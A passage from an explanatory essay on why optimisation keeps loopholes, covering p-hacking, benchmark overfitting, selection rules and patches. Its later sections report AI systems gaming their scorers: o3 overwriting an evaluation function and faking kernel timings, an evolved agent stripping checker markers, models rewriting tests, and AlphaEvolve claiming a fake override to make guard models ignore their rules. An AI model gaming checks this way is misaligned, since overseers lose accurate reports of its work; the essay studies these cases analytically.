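where d is the number of weights, T is the number of steps, N is the number of copies and η is the learning rate, with the factor 1/s absorbed into it. With 4 billion weights, 100 steps, 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.00075, this gives 86.6. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After all four tasks the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. Almost all of the movement was therefore random drift, and the part that improved the model's answers was tiny by comparison.

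This drift can affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. Training on mathematics with the evolution strategy shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. On the first task alone, the evolution strategy's divergence was slightly lower than GRPO's, which roughly agrees with Qiu and colleagues. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the evolution strategy does not always produce lower KL divergence.

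Their result also complicates the claim that exploits lack good neighbours. If most directions hardly affect behaviour, neither does most of a random perturbation, and an exploit might survive it as easily as an honest solution. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) go further in *ESSAM*, claiming that a plain evolution strategy tends to end at sharp peaks, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues' explanation requires. Their evidence is that average accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76.0% to 78.3% when they added a step that steers the search towards flatter regions. This evidence is indirect, because a gain in accuracy doesn't show how sharp the original peaks were.

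Hoy and colleagues also tested whether the two methods had ended up in separate basins. They moved in a straight line from the evolution strategy's weights to GRPO's and measured accuracy along the way. Accuracy did not drop substantially between the end points, even though the two methods had changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Both methods had learned to give correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether reward would drop between an honest model and one that prints nonsense. Repeating the test on the short-answer task, between a GRPO model that uses the loophole and an evolution-strategy model that doesn't, would show whether it does.

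## Which loopholes do people find when they tune by hand?

The evolution strategy that found the Q*bert exploits scored 798 copies at every step. A person adjusting a model, a statistical analysis or a product to improve a metric might try 20 versions in a week. On the toy landscape, 20 blind tries have a 2% chance of hitting the plateau, so people who reach a loophole that narrow probably didn't get there by luck.

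People make up for the small number of trials by choosing them well. Because they work from a guess about what raised earlier scores, they can jump to a distant candidate without scoring anything in between. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) gives an example involving the *h-index*. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their publications have at least h citations each. To show how easy the measure was to manipulate, a group of researchers wrote six fake papers that heavily cited the group's own work and posted them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the researchers' h-indices rose dramatically. Random changes to a publication list would practically never have produced this exploit, but the researchers could plan it because they knew the formula and which servers Google Scholar indexed.

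Needing a reason for every change also limits which exploits people find. They are unlikely to find the image exploit made of 150,528 tiny changes, because no single change has a noticeable effect.

### An exploit that needs no insight

People can also exploit random error in the score, which takes no understanding at all. Suppose a researcher analyses data with no real effect in 20 independent ways, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance of at least one significant result is

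1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

This loophole is easy to find because it covers 5% of the candidates, 50 times the share covered by the toy plateau. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% would bring the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%, but the researcher has to count all 20 analyses to work out that threshold.

Picking the highest-scoring system has a similar effect, called the *winner's curse*. If 20 systems are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score is about 1.9 standard deviations too high. For systems that get 80% of questions right, that is about 0.75 percentage points on a 10,000-question test and 7.5 points on a 100-question test. Real systems often get the same questions wrong, which makes the effect smaller.

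Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how few choices a researcher needs to produce a false positive. They simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| Choice the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
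| Whether to add ten participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Four ordinary choices therefore raise the false-positive rate as much as running about 18 independent tests. Checking the results repeatedly also raises it. A researcher who starts with ten participants per group, tests again after each addition and stops at 50 gets a significant result 22% of the time even when there is no real effect.

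Researchers can exploit these loopholes without being dishonest. In roughly 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers had used many different rules to discard reaction times as "too fast", including cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher can pick the one that produces a result and sincerely believe it is the right one.

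The simulations show that flexible analysis can produce false positives, but not how often it does so in practice. Even so, Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the simulations to suggest a high rate of false positives in published psychology.

Simmons and colleagues proposed keeping the 5% threshold and having researchers disclose how they searched. Researchers would choose a stopping rule in advance and report every variable and condition, so readers could judge how many chances a result had to appear.

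### Did researchers overfit their benchmarks?

Machine-learning researchers run the same risk when they tune many versions of a system on one test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls this common practice. Reusing the test set can cause *adaptive overfitting*, a gain in the test score that wouldn't carry over to new questions.

In principle the gain can be large, because a search with a memory can combine its tries instead of keeping only the luckiest. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will get about 51.6% right. But if the person flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets, the combined answers will get about 60% right on this test, though they would still get 50% on new questions.

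Two studies from 2019 found much less overfitting than many researchers had feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

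If overfitting had caused these drops, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Instead, the models with the highest original scores tended to lose less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The models' ranking also barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later attributed most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new test set was matched to the old one, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

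Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and their scores on a hidden part decide the winner. The public leaderboard shows each contestant's highest public score, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, and that score tends to overstate performance because it is the best of several tries (the winner's curse). But even among the best entries, any overfitting typically came to less than one percentage point. The contests with large gaps between public and hidden scores mostly had tiny test sets, one with only 90 public examples, or had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

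The size of the test sets explains part of this. One contest drew 35,247 entries, but its public test set had 249,344 examples. If every entry had been equally good, the luckiest would have gained only about 0.4 points.

The way contestants search probably helped too, since people usually change a model for a reason that would also apply to new data. By contrast, *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a contest on detecting Higgs bosons that said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one.

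*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews several explanations for why reusing a test set has only mild effects. One proposal estimates overfitting from the number of bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A 20-bit description picks out one of about a million models, and choosing the luckiest of a million adds at most about 2.6 percentage points on a test with 10,000 questions. A model tuned by hand for good reasons may have a short description, whereas the majority vote of random answers needs a very long one.

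Newer benchmarks may be less robust. Researchers have often attributed the good results to people responding mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, an idea associated with *The Ladder* (2015), which proposed a leaderboard designed to resist overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports many criteria and users can weight them as they like. With enough criteria, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirmed the weakness, but it is not yet known how often it affects ordinary development.

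Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, some base models (models that have not yet been fine-tuned) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving these examples no credit substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. The 2019 studies looked for overfitting from repeated testing, so their results don't rule out inflated scores from leaked answers.

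### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models.

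In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They also entered two identical copies of a model in the real Arena, where one scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

The Arena's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

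LMArena's estimate looks plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points above its true rating by chance. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how often they win votes.

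New votes correct only for luck, so a variant that wins because voters like its style will keep winning however many people vote. This is a problem for LMArena's argument that it is good to help companies find their best model. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites a possible explanation, which is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had. That would be an exploit found by insight, and testing many variants would help a company refine it.

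Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The software developer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first response for not addressing the hidden scores. LMArena later said it would mark a published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This policy deals with the winner's curse, but the objective is still voters' preferences.

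### Poor methods without bad intentions

A community can settle on an exploit that none of its members is looking for. Smaldino and McElreath modelled 100 laboratories that test new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Each laboratory has a level of *effort*, e, between 1 and 100. Higher effort reduces false positives but slows the work:

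false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

Here W is *power*, the chance of detecting an effect that is real. With W fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following results.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

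In each period an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a strong record, sometimes with small random changes. No laboratory cheats or changes its own methods. But those that happen to put in less effort publish more, so new laboratories copy them more often, and average effort falls. Because every small cut in effort produces more papers, small changes are enough to bring effort all the way down.

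Replicating earlier studies slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Effort eventually reached its lowest levels even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times its reward for a new finding. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and ended up with the best records.

The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and showed no sign of improving, despite decades of advice to increase it. The model would explain this, but so would researchers knowingly choosing cheap studies. A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, looks at ways to change the incentives, such as publishing negative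 results.

### What gets past inspection

People also inspect what a search has found, reject results that look wrong, and fix the objective to block them, as someone might after seeing the robot arm flip the Lego block. This removes many exploits, but the obvious ones go first.

Suppose a search returns 1,000 high-scoring candidates, of which 90 are obvious exploits and ten are exploits that look like successes. If an inspector catches 95% of the obvious exploits and 5% of the others, about 14 of the 100 exploits remain. The share of exploits that look like successes rises from a tenth to about two-thirds. A second inspection would leave about nine exploits, nearly all of which look like successes.

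Simmons and colleagues ran two experiments with real participants and used flexible analysis to get a significant result from each. In one, students felt older after hearing a children's song than after hearing an instrumental piece (p = 0.033). In the other, students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the instrumental piece (p = 0.040). Anyone can reject the second finding, because a song can't change a date of birth, but the first is just plausible enough to publish.

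A repair can also move the problem to something nobody measures. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort fixed and let power evolve, power rose until every study gave a positive result. They considered this unrealistic, partly because institutions can measure some aspects of power and enforce a standard. But when they held power fixed, effort fell instead, which produced false positives that peer reviewers find very hard to recognise.

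A programming error in Smaldino and McElreath's own model produced a result that looked reasonable. A laboratory's inherited tendency to replicate had no effect on its behaviour, so one figure showed replication rising slowly to about 8% of studies, which fitted the paper's argument. The error went unnoticed for years, until *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reported a new version of the model, programmed from the published description without first reading the original code. In the new version, replication rose to nearly 100% before falling again, although effort still declined, as the original paper had concluded. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught the error.

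## Once a loophole is found, why does the search keep it?

A retention rule uses only scores, so it keeps a high-scoring exploit just as it would keep a good design. Rules differ in how quickly an exploit displaces the other candidates, and in how often the exploit is lost by chance before that happens.

Suppose a population has 1,000 candidates. One is an exploit that scores 1.0, and the other 999 are legitimate designs that score 0.9. If the search fills each new generation with copies of the best candidate, the exploit makes up the entire next generation.

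*Tournament selection* is slower. The search draws two candidates at random, copies the better one into the next generation, and does this 1,000 times. A copy is honest only if both draws were honest, so each generation squares the honest share. After t generations it is

0.999^(2^t)

This drops below a half once 2^t exceeds 693, which takes 10 generations.

*Proportionate selection* copies candidates with a probability proportional to their scores. Each generation multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest designs by 1.0/0.9, so after t generations the ratio is

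(1/999) × (1.0/0.9)^t

It reaches 1 after 66 generations. Goldberg and Deb give both formulas in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* and check them against simulations.

The formulas describe average growth, but a single copy can still disappear by chance. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) calls this selection noise, or genetic drift. Under proportionate selection, each draw has about a 1 in 900 chance of picking the exploit, so 1,000 independent draws all miss it 33% of the time. Tournaments of two make 2,000 draws, which all miss it with probability 0.999^2000, or 14%.

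| Retention rule | Generations until half are exploits | Chance of losing the first copy in one generation | Chance of ever losing the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the single best | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tournaments of 16 | 3 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 9 million |
| Tournaments of two | 10 | 14% | 20% |
| Proportionate selection | 66 | 33% | 81% |

The last column assumes that copies multiply independently while rare. Proportionate selection therefore usually loses a newly found exploit unless mutation keeps producing it. *Elitism*, which copies the best candidate unchanged into every new generation, removes this risk and protects a rare good design in the same way.

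The selection rules differ much more when the exploit's lead is small. If the exploit scored only 0.901, proportionate selection would need about 6,200 generations. Tournaments of two would still need 10, because they use only the order of the scores.

### When the scorer is noisy

If every scoring adds a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the exploit's lead, the exploit wins only 76% of its tournaments against honest designs and takes 16 generations to spread to half the population. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) reports similar evidence that noise weakens selection by adding sampling error.

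Scoring error matters most when the search keeps only the single best candidate. The luckiest of the 999 honest designs will score about 1.22, so the exploit ranks first only about 2% of the time. The usual remedy is to score each candidate several times and take the average. With 25 scorings, the error shrinks to 0.02 and the exploit ranks first about 95% of the time. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but it also makes the search more likely to keep an exploit whose high score is repeatable.

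### How a policy supplies its own exploits

When policy gradient makes an exploit more likely, the policy samples it more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the first patterns to take hold had collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate expected from their initial exposure. In the runs with only two planted patterns, the figure was 2.1 to 3.4 times.

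This feedback can also widen a small lead. Suppose a policy produces one exploit in 2% of its answers and another in 1%, and both earn a reward of 1 while honest attempts earn 0. Training pushes each behaviour in proportion to its probability, so the first exploit gets twice the push. When the first reaches 50% of answers, the second is at only about 7%. Proportionate selection would keep the ratio at two to one, because both exploits earn the same reward.

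Lyu and colleagues describe exploitation within a run as winner-take-all, although a pattern that the judge accepts more often can later replace the first.

Training does little to remove an established exploit. If the scorer always accepts the exploit and it makes up 99% of answers, 92% of groups of eight answers contain nothing else, so every advantage in those groups is zero. Even when a group includes a correct answer, that answer's reward is no higher than that of the exploits in the group.

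Gradient descent keeps an exploit for a simpler reason. On the toy plateau, the slope is zero and small steps never raise the score, so the search stays there even if a better solution lies a short distance away, beyond a region of lower scores.

### Limiting how far retention goes

Stopping the search early can limit retention. After 20 generations of proportionate selection, the exploit in the worked case would make up only about 0.8% of the population.

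A penalty on KL divergence has a similar effect. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, it multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest answers by

e^(0.1/β)

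If the exploit starts at 0.1% of answers, it reaches 13% when β is 0.02, the same share as after about 47 generations of proportionate selection. Halving β to 0.01 raises the exploit's share to 96%.

Gao and colleagues found something similar when they trained language models with different KL penalties. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made that score level off sooner, much like early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score without measurably improving the true one. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

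Neither limit distinguishes an exploit from an equally rare good answer with the same score. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, but it requires an upper bound on how much the true reward can differ from the proxy. A designer who doesn't know what the proxy leaves out may have no basis for choosing that bound.

### Fragile and durable exploits

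An evolutionary search also has to copy an exploit without breaking it. Suppose the exploit fails if mutation changes any of 20 parts, while the intended solution depends on only five. Mutation changes each part with probability u, and a broken copy scores 0. Under proportionate selection, the growth of each type depends on its score times the share of its copies that still work:

exploit: 1.0 × (1 − u)^20

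intended solution: 0.9 × (1 − u)^5

The exploit wins 0.98 to 0.90 at a mutation rate of 0.1%, but loses 0.67 to 0.81 at 2%. The outcome changes at a rate of about 0.7%.

Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest", because a lower but broader peak beats a higher, narrower one. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested it with computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, and in each pair one population mutated four times as fast as the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made these 12 pairs of programs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every case, the slower-copying but more robust program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

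*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar pattern, in which the share of lethal mutations fell as networks evolved at a high mutation rate.

Populations on broad peaks don't always win, however. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in all but one pairing, even though the two had comparable overall replication rates. In the exception, the mutation rate was close to the level at which the steep population could no longer maintain itself.

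The retention rule can also protect a fragile exploit. Under tournaments of two, a rare exploit gets about two copies per generation, however small its fitness advantage. In the example with 20 parts, it can so spread at mutation rates of up to 3.4%, about five times the limit under proportionate selection. Elitism preserves an unmutated copy whatever the mutation rate.

High mutation rates favour the intended solution only if it is more robust to mutation than the exploit. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is a component of fitness, so the flattest type wins because it is the fittest under those conditions. But the exploit may be the more robust one. A test function that always returns "true" has few parts that mutation can break, whereas a correct program may have dozens. Both mutation and the averaging in an evolution strategy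 would then favour the exploit.

### Methods that keep low scorers

Some evolutionary methods keep low-scoring candidates because a good design may descend from poor ones. Suppose a robot's score in a maze is its closeness to the exit, but the only route out first leads away from the exit. A search that keeps only high scorers will discard the robots that start along this route and keep those stuck in the dead end nearest the exit.

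*Novelty search* ignores the score and selects candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already recorded. An exploit has an advantage only while it is unusual, so the search eventually stops selecting it. But glitches often produce unusual behaviour, so novelty search may find some exploits that a score-driven search would miss.

*Quality diversity* methods divide possible behaviours into cells, for example by how often a walking robot uses each leg, and keep the highest scorer in each cell. If the honest designs in the worked case occupied 50 cells, an exploit that landed in one of them would replace the design there and leave the other 49. But anyone who then picked the highest scorer overall would still get the exploit. The method also gives no protection if the cells don't separate the exploit from honest behaviour.

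*Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection* compares tournaments with fitness uniform selection, a rule that preserves a range of scores. The rule picks a random score between the lowest and highest in the population, then selects the candidate closest to it. In the worked case, it would select the exploit about half the time from the first generation, a rate that tournaments of two would take much longer to reach. But the exploit's share would stay near half, because any score picked below 0.95 selects an honest design.

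### What happens after a patch?

Keeping honest candidates matters most when someone finds and closes the loophole. After about 13 generations of tournaments, the population in the worked example would contain roughly one honest design, leaving the search little to build on. Similarly, if honest answers have fallen to 0.1% of a policy's output, they return as slowly as a rare exploit spreads.

The toy landscape shows how a patch can be too narrow. Suppose the designer changes the plateau's score to 0. On the isolated version, the intended solution becomes the highest point, although a gradient search already on the plateau would stay there because it has no slope to follow. On the ramped version, the top tenth of the ramp still scores above 0.9 and is 30 times as wide as the plateau, so most searches that used the old loophole would end up just beside it.

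In experiments with language models, the search moved to another loophole when the patch covered only one. In one of the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit, the pattern with the next-highest exposure replaced it. In the other, a fake system notice was expected to replace it. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it already accepted the policy's answers 26% of the time on average, so training barely reinforced the notice, and the pattern with the third-highest exposure took over.

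Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, closed one loophole in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model replaced the test with a worthless one in 2.0% of answers and removed the test's check on the permitted numbers in 1.6%. After ordinary training, most answers contained worthless tests. Penalising worthless tests eliminated them, but the model then removed the check in about 26% of answers. Larger or smaller penalties gave much the same result. Someone who monitored only for worthless tests could have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

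Khalifa and colleagues had better results with a penalty on the same puzzle, as the true reward recovered and kept improving for the rest of training. They used a different model, but they also had information about whether an answer was really correct or a cheat, whereas Ward and colleagues deliberately limited their monitor to one exploit. Penalties may therefore work well when they cover every loophole the policy can reach, which is hard to ensure outside a test environment.

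Repeated patching doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose strategies in 72 simulated settings based on laws and other social rules. After each training iteration, they added a rule against every successful exploit, and strategies that broke these rules earned nothing. The model kept finding new loopholes, including subtler ones. In settings based on real regulations, it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that authorities later closed, compared with 43% for a model that saw its own growing list of patches but received no training. However, the reward included a bonus for beating the previous best score, so a search that settled on an ordinary, compliant strategy would have missed that bonus.

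Whether a policy returns to honest work also depends on how much reward honest work gets. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. At first, the models wrote tests that their own programs failed. After about ten steps, they stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25 they cheated again, this time with tests that printed a message and checked nothing. The same sequence occurred with five random seeds for each model.

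When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other, which solved fewer, went back to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The first exploit had failed without a patch, but the result suggests that a patch works better if the policy can already earn a reasonable reward without cheating.

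*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a form of repeated repair that uses people's preferences to correct a faulty reward, trains a policy on the corrected reward and repeats. It proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as a chosen reference policy. The proof assumes that the preferences reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one. The final policy may not beat the reference, so the guarantee is of little use if the reference is poor.

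A designer can sometimes remove the opportunity for an exploit instead of changing the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that game a training signal from those that break the intended limits of their environment. In the second case, fixing the environment may be easier than changing the reward. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying a model write access to its tests is generally simpler than training it not to rewrite them.

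Ward and colleagues instead let the model learn the exploit but confine it to weights that they can later remove. They add two sets of weights to the model, one of which is disposable. When the monitor flags an answer, training updates only the disposable set; otherwise it updates both. The reward stays the same, so the model gains nothing by switching to an exploit that the monitor misses. On the arithmetic puzzle, the full model replaced the test with a worthless one in up to 38% of answers, but cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the disposable weights. The remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before reinforcement learning. The selective updates mattered too, because a version that updated both sets on every answer still cheated about 22% of the time after the removal.

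## What changes when a language model proposes the candidates?

Retention works the same way when a language model writes the candidates, because the search keeps a high-scoring exploit no matter what produced it. The proposal rule changes much more, because a model that has read code, game rules and accounts of past exploits can write a complete exploit within a few tries, without building it up through partial versions that each raise the score.

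Suppose a program can pass a test by containing one particular 30-character line, which makes the test always return "true". A half-written line crashes the program, so a search can't build the line through gradual improvements. If blind mutation fills the line with random choices from 95 keyboard characters, each attempt has about a 1 in 10^59 chance of writing it. A language model that writes the line in one of every 200 programs has an even chance of producing it within 139 proposals. The model proposes programs related in meaning to the current one, and adding this line changes the meaning only slightly, even though it is a large change to the text.

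These numbers exaggerate the difference, because many lines would have the same effect and evolutionary methods often mutate whole instructions instead of characters. Blind evolution also produced the program in Lehman and colleagues' collection that deleted its target files. We therefore have to ask of each exploit whether a blind search could have assembled it.

What changes also depends on how the model is used. A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, can supply mutations to an evolutionary loop. An agent, a language model that can run programs and use other tools, can revise its own work against a score. Some agents can also read the scoring code or infer how the grading works.

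### Frozen models in an evolutionary loop

AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the better programs found so far, asks for modified versions and keeps the high scorers. It needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and report a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

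One problem asked for a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals by sampling the function at a limited number of points, which can miss tall, narrow spikes between them. Every attempt eventually led to a highly irregular function that made the estimates inaccurate. The exploit was detectable because the scores exceeded 0.411, which earlier work had proved to be an upper bound on the ratio, but few objectives have a proven bound.

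Random mutation could plausibly have found the same exploit. Many random functions are irregular, and some cause larger errors than others, so selection could have increased the error gradually. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which had worked well on similar problems.

Exploiting a loophole in a tiling problem took even less knowledge. The prompt asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but the scorer tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal on those grids but unreliable on others. Like the leap-year rule that passed four tests, these programs satisfied every case the scorer checked.

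Another exploit required knowledge of language. In a logic puzzle, three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and a program could ask the guards two yes-or-no questions. The guards, played by cheap language models, lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. The score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win $110 if the guards followed their rules. The strategy averaged only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't reliably answer questions about what they would say if asked something else. AlphaEvolve then tried other ways of questioning them.

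| Approach to the guards | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Logically correct question | $83 |
| The same question, reworded | $93 to $94 |
| Request for an objective fact check | $96 |
| Request to answer as the truthful guard | $98 |
| Claim that a system error required truthful answers | $103 |
| Claim that an override had suspended the guard's rules | $110 |

The model wrote in its notes that it changed its approach because the guards are language models playing a role, and a well-made prompt can override their instructions. The scores rose gradually, although some of the smaller gains may have been luck. But only a search that could write sentences could have followed that rise. Random choices among 26 letters and a space would produce a given 50-character request less than once in 10^71 tries.

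The scorer also made the exploit worthwhile by underpaying legitimate strategies. If the guards had been reliable, the logical strategy would have earned $110, and no exploit could have beaten it.

In a related experiment, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask a cheap language model simple questions about it. The best programs worded their questions so that the reply revealed the function. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by restricting replies to "yes" or "no", but the cheap model still often answered incorrectly.

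In 2025, Sakana AI reported large speed-ups from a similar loop, the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and evolve *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips. Outside users found that some of the speed-ups were not real. The company then acknowledged that a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Blind mutation might have found this exploit too, since deleting part of a kernel makes it faster and a faulty check may accept the result.

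*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own code. A parent agent reads the logs of its own evaluation, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself, while the underlying language model stays frozen. One run raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, from 20% to 50% with only 80 new agents. Random changes to the code would probably have left most of those 80 agents unable to run.

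In a separate test, the goal was to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they hadn't. One agent removed the markers that the checking code relied on, which earned it a high score without fixing the problem. The experimenters discovered this by inspecting the agent's code. Such exploits were more common when the agent could see the checking functions. Random deletion could also have removed the markers, but it would have done so equally often whether the functions were visible or hidden, so the difference suggests that the model was using what it knew about the scorer.

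### Agents that revise their own work

An agent working alone chooses which change to try and which version to submit. As with best-of-n, more tries make a rare exploit more likely to turn up. The agent can then keep that version because it scores best, even though the model's weights don't change. Flynn (2026) found in *Fidelity Regret* that when frozen models designed genetic circuits, more search increased the harm from a faulty score only when the models saw that score.

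METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, has found many exploits by agents. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that looked up the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to run almost instantly. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success.

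A blind mutator would be very unlikely to find the kernel exploit. The program had to locate the answer inside another running program, return it in the right form and disable accurate timing. The lookup would raise the program's score only once it worked completely. However, someone who knows the programming language well could describe the plan in a sentence.

METR found these cases partly by checking runs with unusually high scores. That doesn't work when a task is only passed or failed, so METR also had another language model search the transcripts, and people then reviewed the runs it flagged. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an older Claude model, it found five exploits in total, but only two of them turned up in both searches. METR therefore thinks its figures may be significant underestimates.

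Exploits can also make a capability measurement almost meaningless. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if the same behaviour counts as success. The gap is probably so large because cheating on a long task need not take longer than cheating on a short one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, and that METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of its abilities.

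### Agents that can see or infer the grading

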